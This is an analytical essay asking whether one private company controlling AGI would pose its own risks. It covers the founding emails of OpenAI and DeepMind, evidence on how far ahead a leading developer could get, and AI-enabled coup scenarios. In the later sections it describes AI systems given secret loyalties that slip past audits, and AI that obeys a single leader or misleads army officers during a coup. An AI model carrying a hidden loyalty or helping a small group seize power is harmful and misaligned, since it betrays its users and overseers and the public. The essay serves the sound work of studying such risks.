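# Would control of AGI by a single private developer create risks of its own?

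## What does it mean for one company to control AGI, and why does it worry people?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled humans. Several companies are trying to build one. Some people fear that if a single company built AGI first and kept it to itself, the company might use it for military or commercial ends, or make decisions that affect everyone without consulting anyone else. This fear is older than OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and some of the people who run the leading AI companies share it.

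Definitions of AGI vary. The OpenAI Charter, a statement of the company's principles, defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is stricter than the definition above because the system must outperform humans and do so largely on its own. It is also narrower because it counts only work that somebody would pay for. A company could therefore own a system that is AGI by one definition but not by the other, and whether a promise about "AGI" covered that system would depend on the definition used. Agreeing on a test has proved hard. Goertzel and Pitt (2012), in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, mention a workshop where a dozen specialists tried to devise one and reached no definitive conclusion.

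### What the owner of a model owns, and what it decides

A frontier developer is an organization that trains AI models that are among the most capable yet built. Training produces a model's weights, the numbers the model has learned, and anyone who has the weights can run, copy or change the model. If the developer keeps the weights private, the model is closed, and other people can use it only on the developer's terms, usually by sending requests to the developer's computers. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, whose weights have been published, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

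Internal deployment is a developer's use of its own models, including unreleased ones, so its best system may work for the company alone before any customer sees it. The best developer's lead is the number of months the next-best developer would need to match it.

The owner of a closed model decides how to train it, including which data to use, which behaviour to reward, and whose wishes the model should follow when its maker and its user want different things. It decides whether the public, a few approved organisations or only its own staff may use the model. It sets the price, the forbidden uses and the grounds for cutting off a customer, and it can change them. It also decides what to tell outsiders about the model's abilities and failures, and whether to tell them that the model exists.

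These are ordinary powers for a company to have over its product, and using them is often prudent. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) recalls that OpenAI, which he runs, once hesitated to release the weights of GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared the effect on society. He now calls that worry misplaced. Both the caution and the change of mind may have been sensible, but the company made both judgements itself. Altman also promises users broad latitude, but says there may be periods when OpenAI has to trade some of their "empowerment" for "resilience" against new dangers. The document does not specify who would declare such a period.

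Saying that "the company" controls AGI also leaves unclear who is in charge. A chief executive, a board, a large investor and the engineers with access to the weights may all want different things. Shareholdings are not enough to identify who could give the model an order that it would carry out. At OpenAI, for example, Fortune (2026) puts the nonprofit foundation's stake after a restructuring at 26% and Microsoft's at 27%, so neither has a majority.

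### The argument in five premises

The fear of a single private owner of AGI rests on a series of claims that depend on one another, though people usually express it as one thought. Those who reject it tend to reject different claims.

1. One developer may get far ahead of all the others.
2. The lead would give that developer power over other people.
3. The developer would have motives to use that power for military or commercial ends, or to act alone.
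4. Nothing would reliably stop it.
5. Public or shared access would lower the danger.

The claims about the lead, the power, the motives and the missing restraint describe a problem. The claim about access proposes a remedy that does not follow from them. Someone could agree that a company with AGI would be dangerous but think a government with AGI would be more dangerous, or expect published weights to help criminals do harm.

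The diagnosis is only as likely as its whole chain. Write L for a large lead, P for power over others, M for a motive to use it and N for the absence of any reliable restraint. The probability that all four hold is

P(L) × P(P given L) × P(M given L and P) × P(N given L, P and M).

Suppose, for illustration, that each of the four factors is 70%. Their product is about 24%, which is far lower than the argument sounds when told as a story, but still very high for a harm of this size. The calculation also leaves out the possibility that two or three companies could together hold much the same power without any of them having a large lead, so doubt about the lead weakens the worry but doesn't remove it.

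The premise about motives covers greed, as in a company that sells to armies or crushes its competitors, but it also covers a company whose leaders mean well, believe they have little time, and decide that consulting anybody would take too long. Their good intentions may make the outcome better, but the people who live with the decision still had no say in it.

### When is a risk really about private control?

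Many fears about AGI have little to do with who owns it. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) sort AI risks by their main cause. Misuse is when people use AI to do harm, and misalignment is when an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend. Systemic risks arise from how AI is integrated into society, without any one actor planning the result. Grey and Segerie include the concentration of power among these systemic risks.

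A company that used AGI to dominate others doesn't fit neatly into this scheme. Grey and Segerie list corporations among the possible misusers, so a deliberate grab for power would be misuse, while a company that drifted into dominance by selling a good product would be a systemic risk. The worry about private control covers both, so it needs a separate test. A risk is distinct to private control if it would remain even when the model obeyed its owner and no outsider could access it, and if it would change if someone else owned the model.

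An AI system that deceives its developer and pursues its own goal is a misalignment risk, because the danger would disappear if the model obeyed its owner. The test also excludes a criminal who steals the weights and uses them to attack a hospital, because it assumes that outsiders cannot get in. Mass unemployment through automation is harder to place. It could happen with an obedient, secure model, but it could also happen under a public owner, though ownership would change who collects the gains. The risk that a developer denies its best model to competitors while using it to enter their markets passes the test, because the model is obedient, no outsider is involved, and a different owner might have no reason to behave that way.

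A risk meets the second half of the test if it would change under a new owner, even if the change is for the worse. A new owner might, for example, replace the commercial motive with a political one. Passing the test therefore shows that ownership matters to a risk, but not which owner would be safest.

### Where the worry comes from

Goertzel and Pitt, whose own AGI project, OpenCog, was open source, gave one early statement of the worry. They compared development by a select group in a secret installation with public development like that of the Linux operating system, and preferred the second. Their first reason was distrust of "self-appointed elite groups that claim that they know what's best for everyone", even if the members are saints. They also expected a closed project to get less criticism of its design and so keep more of its errors. They denied that secrecy keeps dangerous people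 out, since an outside force can seize a closed group, somebody can subvert its leaders, and a member can defect for money or power.

Goertzel and Pitt conceded that terrorists might use an open project to build something terrible. Terrorist groups had so far made little use of the dangerous knowledge already in public, which Goertzel and Pitt attributed to the kind of people who join them, but they admitted that nobody could say how far this pattern would hold. They thought it impossible to weigh the dangers of open and closed development rigorously, and offered their preference for openness as an intuition. They also distrusted closed elites of any sort, and a secret government laboratory would have worried them for the same reason, so their paper supports wider access much more directly than it supports public ownership.

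Two years later, in January 2014, Google bought DeepMind, a London laboratory with the declared aim of building AGI, and the question of control came up in the sale. Efrati (2014), in *Google Beat Facebook for DeepMind, Creates Ethics Board*, cited two people familiar with the deal who said Google had agreed to set up an ethics board to guard against abuse of the technology. According to Trusted Reviews' *What is Google DeepMind?*, the sellers also required that nobody use DeepMind's work for military or intelligence purposes. TIME's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military* describes the condition as a pledge against military or weapons use, obtained by Hassabis, one of DeepMind's founders. The difference could matter, since much intelligence work involves no weapons. Both versions rest on journalists' reporting, with no published contract to check them against.

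About five years after the sale, Hodson gave a fuller account in *DeepMind and Google*. He described the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, a contract that would put DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever it was created, under the control of a governing panel. One anonymous source told him the contract was legally binding, and another said that all three founders sat on the panel. DeepMind would not answer his detailed questions about it. The Guardian had asked both companies about the ethics board several times and got one answer on the record. In January 2016, Hassabis said that the board had met, but that it was internal and discussed confidential matters.

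If these reports are right, people who expected to build AGI did not want their own parent company to have sole control of it, and they thought military use was likely enough that it should be ruled out in advance. But their solution moved control from a large private group to a very small one whose membership was secret. TIME describes the pledge against military use as no longer in force, and Axios' *Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI* (2025) reports that Google has dropped the passage in its AI principles that forbade such use.

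OpenAI's founders had DeepMind in mind when they set up OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015. *An Open Letter*, from Not For Private Gain, a campaign to keep the company under nonprofit control, argues that they chose this structure because they thought the public would suffer if a business developed AGI for its own profit. In a November 2015 email that OpenAI (2024) later published, Sam Altman planned a bylaw requiring the board's consent before the release of any technology that might endanger humanity.

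In July 2017 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research head, and his co-founder Greg Brockman had reason to believe that the hardware for AGI would cost less than $10 billion, which was still far more than a nonprofit could easily raise. Brockman sketched a path from nonprofit to for-profit to "Government project (when: ??)". That summer the founders began negotiating a for-profit company with Elon Musk, who was helping to fund OpenAI. By OpenAI's account, Musk wanted a majority of the shares, the post of chief executive and absolute control. But in an email that September, Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", that this would change quickly, and that his influence would fall to about a quarter on a board of sixteen.

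Sutskever and Brockman were not reassured, and on 20 September 2017 they wrote to Musk and Altman that the proposed structure gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", while OpenAI's goal was "to avoid an AGI dictatorship". They added that they shared Musk's fear that Hassabis might create one.

Most of the five-premise argument is already in this letter. Its writers assume that the company might succeed and that success would bring power over the world. Musk had said that he did not want to control the final AGI, and they answered that intentions can change as the prize comes closer. He had also told them that their greatest power was their freedom to resign, but they replied that once a company is on track to AGI, the company matters more than any individual in it. As a remedy, they wanted another private structure, in which no single person could become a dictator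 if they chose to. This was much less than public or shared access. They were also uneasy about Altman, and asked him why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him. They admitted that the prospect of financial return had led them to neglect the question of control. Musk answered nine minutes later that he had had enough, and that he would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to staying.

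OpenAI published these emails in December 2024, while Musk was suing it, and it chose and redacted them to make a case against him. The wording appears accurate, since ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* quotes the same lines from emails that came out in the court case. OpenAI's account of the negotiation deserves more caution.

OpenAI made a public commitment about this fear in its Charter, which heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* dates to 2018. It promised to use any influence it gains over AGI's deployment for the benefit of all, and to avoid enabling uses that "harm humanity or unduly concentrate power". The Charter doesn't define "unduly" or name an outside judge of it. To prevent a reckless race, OpenAI also promised to stop competing with and start helping any careful, "value-aligned" project that came close to building AGI first, for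 instance once that project had a better-than-even chance of success within two years. But if other developers did the same, one project would be in front with its strongest competitors working for it, which is the situation the promise about concentrated power is meant to guard against. The Charter gives no way to reconcile the two promises.

### Two voices from the present

OpenAI still raises this worry itself. Altman writes that power will either rest with "a small handful of companies" that control superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, or be held by people in a decentralised way, which he thinks is much better. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* adds that power should not be concentrated in the hands of governments or individuals either. Altman's main answer is to give general AI to as many people as possible. But even if a billion people used a closed model every day,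 one owner could still decide how to train it and whom to cut off. Altman also wants democratic processes, not just AI companies, to settle the key decisions about AI, but he doesn't name a specific process.

Dario Amodei, CEO of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, voiced a similar discomfort in September 2026. *Anthropic CEO Says He's 'Uncomfortable' With AI Being Built by Private Companies* (Bolt, 2026) reports that he has always found it strange that a private company is building this technology. He suggested joint governance rather than control by government alone. Anthropic is still building the models. His unease is a poor guide to how likely the danger is, but it makes the fear hard to dismiss as one that only outsiders feel.

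James O'Sullivan, a scholar of digital humanities, argues that talk of superintelligence serves the companies. This is plausible, because a company that warns that its product may one day hold power over the world is also telling investors what the product might be worth and governments whom they need to consult. Meanwhile, the public argues about a future machine and pays less attention to what the company is doing this year.

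OpenAI's documents give this view some support. In January 2018 Brockman wrote to Musk that "our biggest tool is the moral high ground", and listed staying a nonprofit among the ways to keep it. The Charter says that AGI matters so much that OpenAI has to be at the cutting edge, because advocacy alone would not be enough. In both cases the danger becomes a reason for the company to grow. The September 2017 letter is harder to explain as salesmanship. Its writers seem to have meant what they wrote, since they were addressing two colleagues in private and risked a partnership and funding that they badly wanted.

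O'Sullivan's objection does not show that the fear is mistaken, because a belief can be sincere and still be good for business. But it does affect how much weight to give the companies' own statements. When the head of a frontier developer predicts that the leading company will hold enormous power, he is also describing his own firm's prospects, and similar predictions from others in the industry are not independent evidence. This problem most affects the premises about the lead and the power, because they are forecasts about the companies' own products.

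## Could one developer get far ahead of all the others?

Judging by released models, no developer has been far ahead since early 2024. The Epoch Capabilities Index, produced by the research organisation Epoch AI, combines the results of dozens of benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one score per model. OpenAI's GPT-4 topped the index for about a year after its release in March 2023. According to Epoch AI, the second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the top position changed 17 times from February 2024 to the end of June 2026, and that the median time at the top was about seven weeks.

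That count makes the race look more open than it is, because it appears to include times when a company's new model overtook its own previous one. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, for example, came out seven weeks after GPT-5.4 Pro and outscored it. Globaia, a website that charts public data on AI, counts only changes of lead from one company to another and finds 12 between March 2023 and November 2026, which is still about one every four months.

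The top two developers' models were also close in ability. In the scores that Epoch AI published in July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro had 161.3 points and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had 161.0, with an error range of more than ten points around each. Google's best model had 155.1 and Meta's had 154.6. The top score had risen by about 1.3 points a month since August 2025, so Google and Meta were roughly five months behind. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 174, and it was too early to tell whether this was a one-off jump or the start of faster progress.

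Developers of open-weight models were a similar distance back. For each day from January to late May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model and found the last date on which the best model of any kind was not clearly better. The gap averaged four months, up from three in an earlier study, and grew to six if the open-weight model had to score strictly higher than the model it was catching. Chinese models, open and closed, have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months according to Epoch AI. The commentator scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that the size of the gap depends on whether one compares the trailing model with the frontier model just above it, the one just below it, or a trend line. Any such estimate is uncertain by a couple of months.

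### How a small lead could become a large one

One developer might get far ahead if AI did much of the research on AI. A developer trains a model and uses it internally to write code, run experiments and look for cheaper ways to train. This helps the developer build its next model sooner, and the next model is a better researcher. The leader gains most because it has the best model first and can keep it to itself while its competitors work with weaker ones.

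*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) explains why AI could greatly speed up research. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. The computing power used in the largest AI training runs grows about 4.5-fold a year, developers need only about a third as much of it each year for the same performance, and improvements made after training add roughly another threefold gain. Multiplied together, these gains exceed thirtyfold a year. This growth hardly affects the world's total research effort while AI does only a small part of it, but once AI's contribution rivals the human one, the total starts to grow at roughly AI's pace. The argument is about research in general and would hold even if ten companies shared the gains equally.

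To see what happens to a lead, suppose that developer A is four months ahead of developer B. A's AI doubles A's research speed for a year, while B carries on at the old pace. A then makes 24 months of progress, measured at the old pace, and B makes 12, so the lead grows to 4 + 24 − 12 = 16 months. If A's speed triples, the lead is 4 + 36 − 12 = 28 months. In general, if a and b are the two developers' speeds as multiples of the old pace and T is the number of months,

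new lead = old lead + (a − b) × T.

METR, an independent evaluator, measures AI systems by the length of the software tasks they can complete with a 50% success rate. A task's length is the time a skilled person would need to do it. The length AI systems can handle has doubled about every four months since 2023. At that rate, a lead of 16 months is four doublings, so A's systems could handle tasks 16 times as long as B's. A lead of 28 months is seven doublings, or tasks 128 times as long. If B's AI could do a day's work unaided, A's could do about three weeks' work with the 16-month lead and about half a year's with the 28-month lead.

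### What would hold the leader back

This example assumes that B learns nothing from A and gets no help from its own AI for a whole year. The table shows how the lead changes under different assumptions.

| What happens during the year | A's lead at the end, in months at the old pace | Length of A's tasks compared with B's |
|---|---|---|
| A doubles its speed, B does not change | 16 | 16 times |
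| A triples its speed, B does not change | 28 | 128 times |
| A doubles its speed, B goes 1.5 times as fast | 10 | about 6 times |
| A doubles its speed, B picks up half of A's extra progress | 10 | about 6 times |
| A doubles its speed for three months, then runs short of computing power | 7 | about 3 times |
| A doubles its speed, B does the same four months later | 8 | 4 times |
| Both double their speed from the start | 4 | 2 times |

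The case where B follows four months later may be the most realistic, since B would get the same help from its AI once its models were as good as A's had been. B is then eight months behind at the old pace, but at double speed it would need only four months to reach where A is now, so the lead in calendar time has not grown. Yet A's systems can now handle tasks four times as long as B's, compared with twice as long at the start. When everyone accelerates, a lead of a few months can therefore be worth much more than it used to be. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, warning that small gaps in technical skill could turn into large gaps in power.

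There is some evidence that competitors speed up too. Epoch AI found signs of this in the code of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. The share of working days on which contributors merged very-high-effort code rose from about 2% to about 8% in the year to the second quarter of 2026.

Ideas also spread between developers. Papers and products reveal part of a method, and employees who change jobs take know-how with them. OpenAI's o1 was an early reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers, and it kept OpenAI on top for only about three months. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that growth in the top score accelerated by 90% in April 2024, roughly when several leading developers turned to such models. The whole field sped up, and no company got far ahead. But a leader that expects its ideas to leak can publish less. When METR examined Anthropic's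 research in the autumn of 2026, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers.

Computing power limits every developer, though not equally. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 and final training runs took 10%. If most ideas need an experiment, a thousand extra AI researchers will spend much of their time waiting for chips. Some improvements to training also help only in very large runs, so a developer with too few chips could not use them fully. These limits would slow the leading developer down, but they would not necessarily help its rivals. Better models bring in revenue and investment, which pay for more chips. If the leader has more chips to begin with, a shortage may protect its lead.

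### Is AI research already feeding itself?

The most detailed figures come from Anthropic, which divided the work of making its models into 378 kinds of task and rated how much of each Claude did. Anthropic said Claude "leads" a task when it takes a broad request and does most of the work before a person approves the result. Globaia reports that Claude led 1% of the work in March 2026 and 26% in August, and that no part ran without people. Anthropic used Claude to make the ratings, which matched staff ratings exactly 59% of the time, while two staff members matched each other only 35% of the time.

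The share of work that Claude leads is a poor guide to how much it speeds up research. If that 26% took no time and the rest took as long as before, research would go only about a third faster. Claude also helps with most of the remaining work, so the gain could be larger, but the index does not measure how much larger. In September, Anthropic's system card (the report on a model's abilities and risks that a developer publishes with the model) found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress.

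METR's estimate in November was higher. After three months with Anthropic's internal data, scores for unreleased models and staff interviews, it judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speedup, mostly by helping human researchers.

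Cunningham and colleagues ask whether such a speedup could keep itself going, with no growth in staff or computing power from outside. In their model it can if the product of three quantities is greater than one:

(return to research) × (extra research effort from better AI) × (extra capability from better algorithms) > 1.

An algorithm is more efficient if it reaches the same ability with less training. The first quantity compares the growth of this efficiency with the growth of research effort. Both have roughly tripled each year, so this quantity is about 1. The third quantity, estimated from Epoch's index, is about 6.5. The second then has to be more than 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so one extra point on the index must raise research productivity by more than about 15%.

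To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assumed that the older model gave engineers no clear benefit, and for the newer one they used the fourfold gain that Anthropic's engineers reported in a more recent survey. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, or three-fifths of the threshold. The researchers think the engineers probably overestimated the gain. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which is only 2% to 4% per point by the same calculation.

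The loop is therefore probably too weak to sustain itself. But 9% is an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues believe the return per point is rising. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. The latest points may bring a much larger return than the early ones, but nobody outside the companies has the data to check.

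Even a loop that passes the threshold could stall. Suppose that training a model requires two steps of equal cost, and AI makes one of them ten times cheaper. The total cost falls by 45%, but further gains on the same step can never cut it by more than half. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" of this kind, because AI is likely to help most where results are easy to check. They also think AI could improve quickly in mathematics and programming but slowly at messier work. A developer with that kind of lead might not have AGI.

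A loop that falls short of the threshold can still produce a large lead. In the example of A and B, A gets ahead without a self-sustaining loop because its speed doubles for a year while B's doesn't.

The main disagreement now is whether Anthropic's speedup was a one-time jump or the start of a feedback loop. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, put METR's estimate into its model in November 2026. In that model, 2027 brings about two years of progress at the old rate if the pace stays at double, and four to five if each gain speeds up the next. A leader would gain one year on a competitor still at the old pace in the first case, and three to four in the second. All six of the group's forecasters now expect an AI in 2027 that can do all of a company's coding and match its best researchers' judgement. Scheme, another publication, replied that a single jump fits the data just as well.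 METR's report cannot settle this, and it is not independent of the economic study, because Tom Cunningham was the lead author of both.

Index scores offer a rough test of whether a faster pace has produced a larger lead. In October 2025, when Anthropic's faster period began, its best model in Epoch's table had 146.9 points and OpenAI's had 150.5. If Anthropic had doubled its pace while OpenAI stayed at the old one, Anthropic should have been well ahead by the following summer, but the two were level. Anthropic had made up about three months, so either OpenAI also sped up or the released models do not show Anthropic's full progress. Similarly, when METR added other companies' models to its analysis, the estimated speedup fell from 1.9 to 1.4 times. One explanation METR gave is that Anthropic had been behind in 2025, so part of its faster pace was catching up.

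### Does AGI need more than one firm?

Dependence on investors and suppliers may also hold a leader back. *AGI will result from an ecosystem not a single firm* (2025), an essay on the forum LessWrong, makes this argument against AI 2027, a scenario by the AI Futures Project in which one company pulls ahead by automating its own research. The leading company in that scenario never makes a profit, so it would have to keep raising money from investors such as SoftBank. It would also need Microsoft or Oracle for computing and TSMC for chips. These dependencies would limit what its chief executive could do.

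According to the essay, the company would also probably earn less than the scenario assumes. Businesses need other firms to adapt AI to their work, and competitors less than a year behind would push prices down, so OpenAI could hardly charge $10,000 a month for an AI software engineer. It would have to use more of its chips to serve customers, leaving fewer for research and slowing the loop.

These are good reasons to expect slower progress than in AI 2027, but weaker reasons to expect a close race. Shortages of money and chips slow every developer. They narrow the gap between developers only if investors and suppliers spread their support, and many investors would rather put more into whichever company is winning. Developers may also come to rely less on partners to adapt AI to each business, because AGI could do much of that work itself. The essay concedes that its argument increasingly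 breaks down after superintelligence. Investors with a say in the leader's decisions could restrain how it uses its lead without reducing that lead.

### Could a lead stay hidden?

None of the public measures fully accounts for unreleased models. Epoch AI warns that its estimate may understate the gap between open and closed models, partly because leading companies sometimes withhold their most capable ones for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. Its table includes an unreleased Google DeepMind system for mathematics with no score. METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace was higher than the one in Anthropic's latest system card, mainly because METR included newer unreleased models.

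Public rankings can understate the leader's advantage if it withholds its best model for longer than its competitors do. If every developer waits four months before release, the ranking is four months out of date but roughly right. If only the leader waits, it is four months further ahead than it looks, and if progress is twice as fast as before, those four months contain eight months of progress at the old pace. A leader that found using its model for AI research more profitable than selling access might wait much longer, while the public ranking continued to show a close race. METR could not rule this out from its visit, because it saw only one company's unreleased models.

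## How could control of AGI become power over a country, and would alignment prevent it?

Even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers to police cities, collect taxes and run power stations, and any of them can refuse. In October 1973 President Nixon ordered the dismissal of the prosecutor investigating him, and the attorney general and his deputy both left office rather than carry it out. A third official did carry it out. A refusal may not stop a ruler, but it makes an illegitimate order slower, more public and more damaging to the ruler. Soldiers have often refused to help with coups. Companies face a similar check, because employees can resign or tell outsiders what they have seen.

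An AI-enabled coup is an illegitimate seizure of power by a small group, or even one person, that advanced AI makes possible. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that leaders need the cooperation of soldiers, officials and engineers, and that advanced AI could remove this check on their power by doing the work instead. Strikes and civil disobedience would then do little against the new rulers, who would not need the strikers' labour and could eventually replace their own allies too.

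The AI in this argument outperforms the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and hacking, and it can control robots that replace soldiers and manual workers. A company could therefore own AGI, meaning a system that matches skilled humans at most intellectual work, for some time before it had AI this capable. Davidson and colleagues make no claim about how many people would try to seize a country, but they think the most likely plotters would start out wanting much less power than that.

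### Three ways to manage without accomplices

One danger is that a single leader, such as a head of state, a general or a company executive, could exploit an AI workforce that obeys only them. Davidson and colleagues call this obedience singular loyalty. They imagine an army that hurriedly buys robot soldiers during a confrontation with a rival power. The robots are trained to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody has decided which comes first, so they carry out illegal orders in some situations.

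Control of AGI could become power over a country only if the AI is good enough to replace people in an institution, the institution actually replaces them, and the AI's rules either put the leader first or leave open whom to obey in a conflict. This could happen without a plot, because leaders have legitimate authority and it is hard to write down in advance exactly when a machine should disobey them.

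A company head could do the same inside the company without help from any state. In another of their scenarios, a developer trains an AI to replace its senior engineers and follow any legal instruction. Some engineers want ethical limits as well, but managers say these would hurt productivity. The AI will then do things that the human engineers might have refused to do or reported. This removes a check on the chief executive, but it gives the company no power over anyone outside it.

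A secret loyalty could extend that power. An AI system with a secret loyalty has been deliberately made to serve one person or group while appearing to serve its official users. A foreign government or a senior employee might try to create one, but Davidson and colleagues consider leaders of AI companies the greatest risk. AI systems increasingly help to build their successors, so a secret loyalty in one generation could pass to the next and eventually reach the systems that a government or an army uses.

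Several things would have to go right for the plotter. The hidden aim would have to guide the system flexibly in situations nobody had planned for. AI would have to do so much of the developer's research that no employee noticed the tampering, and internal and external tests would have to miss it. A company head might arrange much of this alone, for example by replacing staff and refusing auditors access to the training data. But powerful institutions would still have to choose to adopt the system, and the company does not control that choice.

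Researchers have already trained models that hide their aims, but in April 2025 Davidson and colleagues described this deception as basic and easy to discover. They thought that giving a prominent model a secret loyalty would be very difficult at the time, partly because people still did or supervised the work of developing it.

It is unclear whether detection will keep up. Better AI should also produce better tests, and an auditor who can examine the training data may find a hidden loyalty fairly easily. An auditor with weaker AI than the developer, or without access to that data, would do worse. Secret loyalties would be most dangerous if one developer were far ahead, because nobody else would have tools good enough to check its models.

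A small group could also keep the most useful AI for itself. Company executives and senior officials are best placed to do this, either because their project has a large lead or because they limit who within the project can use its best model. A chief executive could do this without a state's help by restricting a new model to a few people on security grounds. The group could then use it to plan a political campaign, find gaps in the law, break into computer systems or design weapons, while its opponents had nothing comparable.

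How large this advantage might be depends on how many copies of the model the company could run. Davidson and colleagues use an estimate that by 2030 the largest AI company will have chips that perform about 10²³ calculations a second. Estimates of what a human brain does range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. If AI were as efficient as a brain, the number of copies would be between

10²³ ÷ 10¹⁷ = 1 million and 10²³ ÷ 10¹³ = 10 billion.

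Each copy could work nearly five times as many hours as an American employee, so the company would have the equivalent of 5 million to 50 billion workers. That is between a quarter and 2,500 times the number of people who work full-time in research and development worldwide, which is about 20 million. Davidson and colleagues find the upper end more plausible, partly because they expect AI to become more efficient than the brain. Their claim that one project could do more military research in months than the rest of the world does in a decade depends heavily on the workforce being near that upper end.

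These three dangers also make one another worse. For example, a chief executive with exclusive access to the best AI for research could use it to create a secret loyalty that outsiders with weaker tools would miss.

### How a company head might use force

More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010. Some needed only a few battalions, because the plotters kept the rest of the army from intervening. A company head might also succeed without an army as strong as the state's. If the state's forces relied on AI, someone to whom those systems were secretly loyal, or who had far better hacking tools, might disable some of the forces and take over others.

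Control of AGI could enable a coup even if soldiers were still human. Coups often succeed because they appear unstoppable. If most officers took advice from the same AI system, whoever controlled it could have every copy tell them at the same moment that a coup had already succeeded and that the rest of the army supported it.

Davidson and colleagues describe one route to power that doesn't require the state to have military AI. In their scenario, a company automates its own research and then most other work, including physical work. It replaces its employees, raises trillions of dollars, and builds factories and general-purpose robots. When the government tries to break up the company as a monopoly, the chief executive orders the robots to build a large force of tiny drones. The drones neutralise key military and government officials, and the chief executive declares himself acting head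 of state.

This story is disturbing because most of it looks like ordinary business. Until the government steps in, the company raises money, builds factories and sells products, so a regulator looking for a private army would not find one.

### Power without a coup

A company could also gain power over a country by growing. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI and robots to remove the main limit on industrial growth, which is human labour. They give the example of a robot that costs $100,000 and replaces a worker who earns $50,000 a year. If it works five times as many hours, its work is worth about $250,000 a year. Even after $25,000 a year for electricity, repairs and other costs, it pays for itself in less than six months.

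A company that reinvested all this income could double its number of robots about twice a year, if it could build them fast enough and customers still wanted the work. Outside investors could speed up this growth. But the example assumes a robot that can do the job at least as well as a person.

Under ordinary exponential growth, a firm with a head start stays ahead by the same proportion. If growth itself keeps accelerating, the gap widens even when both firms follow the same path. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate this with an economy whose size at time t is e^(t²). If firm A is one unit of time ahead of firm B, then

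size of A ÷ size of B = e^((t+1)²) ÷ e^(t²) = e^(2t+1).

A is about 20 times as large as B when t is 1 and about 150 times as large when t is 2, although B's only disadvantage is that it started later. This is a toy example, and real growth could not accelerate like this for long. If growth slowed because of shortages or saturated markets, B would have a chance to catch up.

The leader could also use its head start to make it harder for rivals to catch up. It might file patents on a scale no company has attempted, or buy minerals, land and sites for power stations before others knew what they were worth. It might build solar farms on the high seas or in space, where property rights are unclear. It could use its temporary influence to shape national and international regulation in its favour.

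A company that controlled AGI might gain power over a country without overthrowing its government. Elections could continue, but if the government depended on the company for economic growth and tax revenue, ministers would hesitate to refuse it anything important. Citizens would also have less influence if AI replaced most labour, because most income would go to the owners of capital and land, and workers could no longer press for change by withholding their work.

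This is less dramatic than a coup but requires fewer unlikely steps. It also leaves the company more dependent on the state. A patent is worth little if courts won't enforce it, and a legislature can repeal a favourable regulation.

### Where a company is weak

There are strong reasons to doubt that a company could take over a country alone. A company has no army, police force or territory, and its data centres stand at known addresses in countries that have all three. The data centres use huge amounts of electricity, usually from a grid that somebody else runs, and they need chips that only a few suppliers can make. A government could cut off the power, freeze the company's bank accounts, seize its buildings or arrest its chief executive.

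Construction also takes time, however fast the research goes. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that new power stations and high-tech factories take about one to three years to build, not counting permit delays. The fastest case they mention, Tesla's factory in Shanghai, took ten months. In another of their examples, automated factories can copy themselves in two years, and three-quarters of them are doing so at any time, so the number of factories grows by 75% every two years and doubles about every two and a half. That growth would transform an economy, but a watchful government would have years to notice it.

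The weapons themselves might be easier to hide. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* includes a calculation that a single large aircraft hangar could hold one lethal drone the size of a large beetle for every person on Earth. But this only shows how little space the drones would need, and the company would still have to design, test and mass-produce them without being caught. For this reason, Davidson and colleagues want governments to oversee factories based on what they could produce at short notice, not just what they produce now.

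The state's advantage also depends on its willingness to act. A government can easily shut down a company whose main product is a chatbot, but would find it much harder once the company runs hospitals, the tax office and air defence. A government that buys AI from several developers could still replace one of them, whereas a government with a single supplier might have no replacement. A government might also learn of the danger too late, because a developer can use its best model internally without telling anyone. And if another country waived its permit rules to attract the company, that country's neighbours would be under pressure to do the same.

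A company head could also make up for these weaknesses by supplying AI to a partner who already has authority over soldiers. Davidson and colleagues count heads of state and military officials among the most likely plotters. The seizure of power would then no longer be purely private, although private control of the model would have helped make it possible.

A coup by a company alone therefore seems to require a near-monopoly on the best AI, a largely automated industry and a state that waits too long to act. Gaining undue influence over a government that depends on the company requires much less.

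### Would alignment prevent it?

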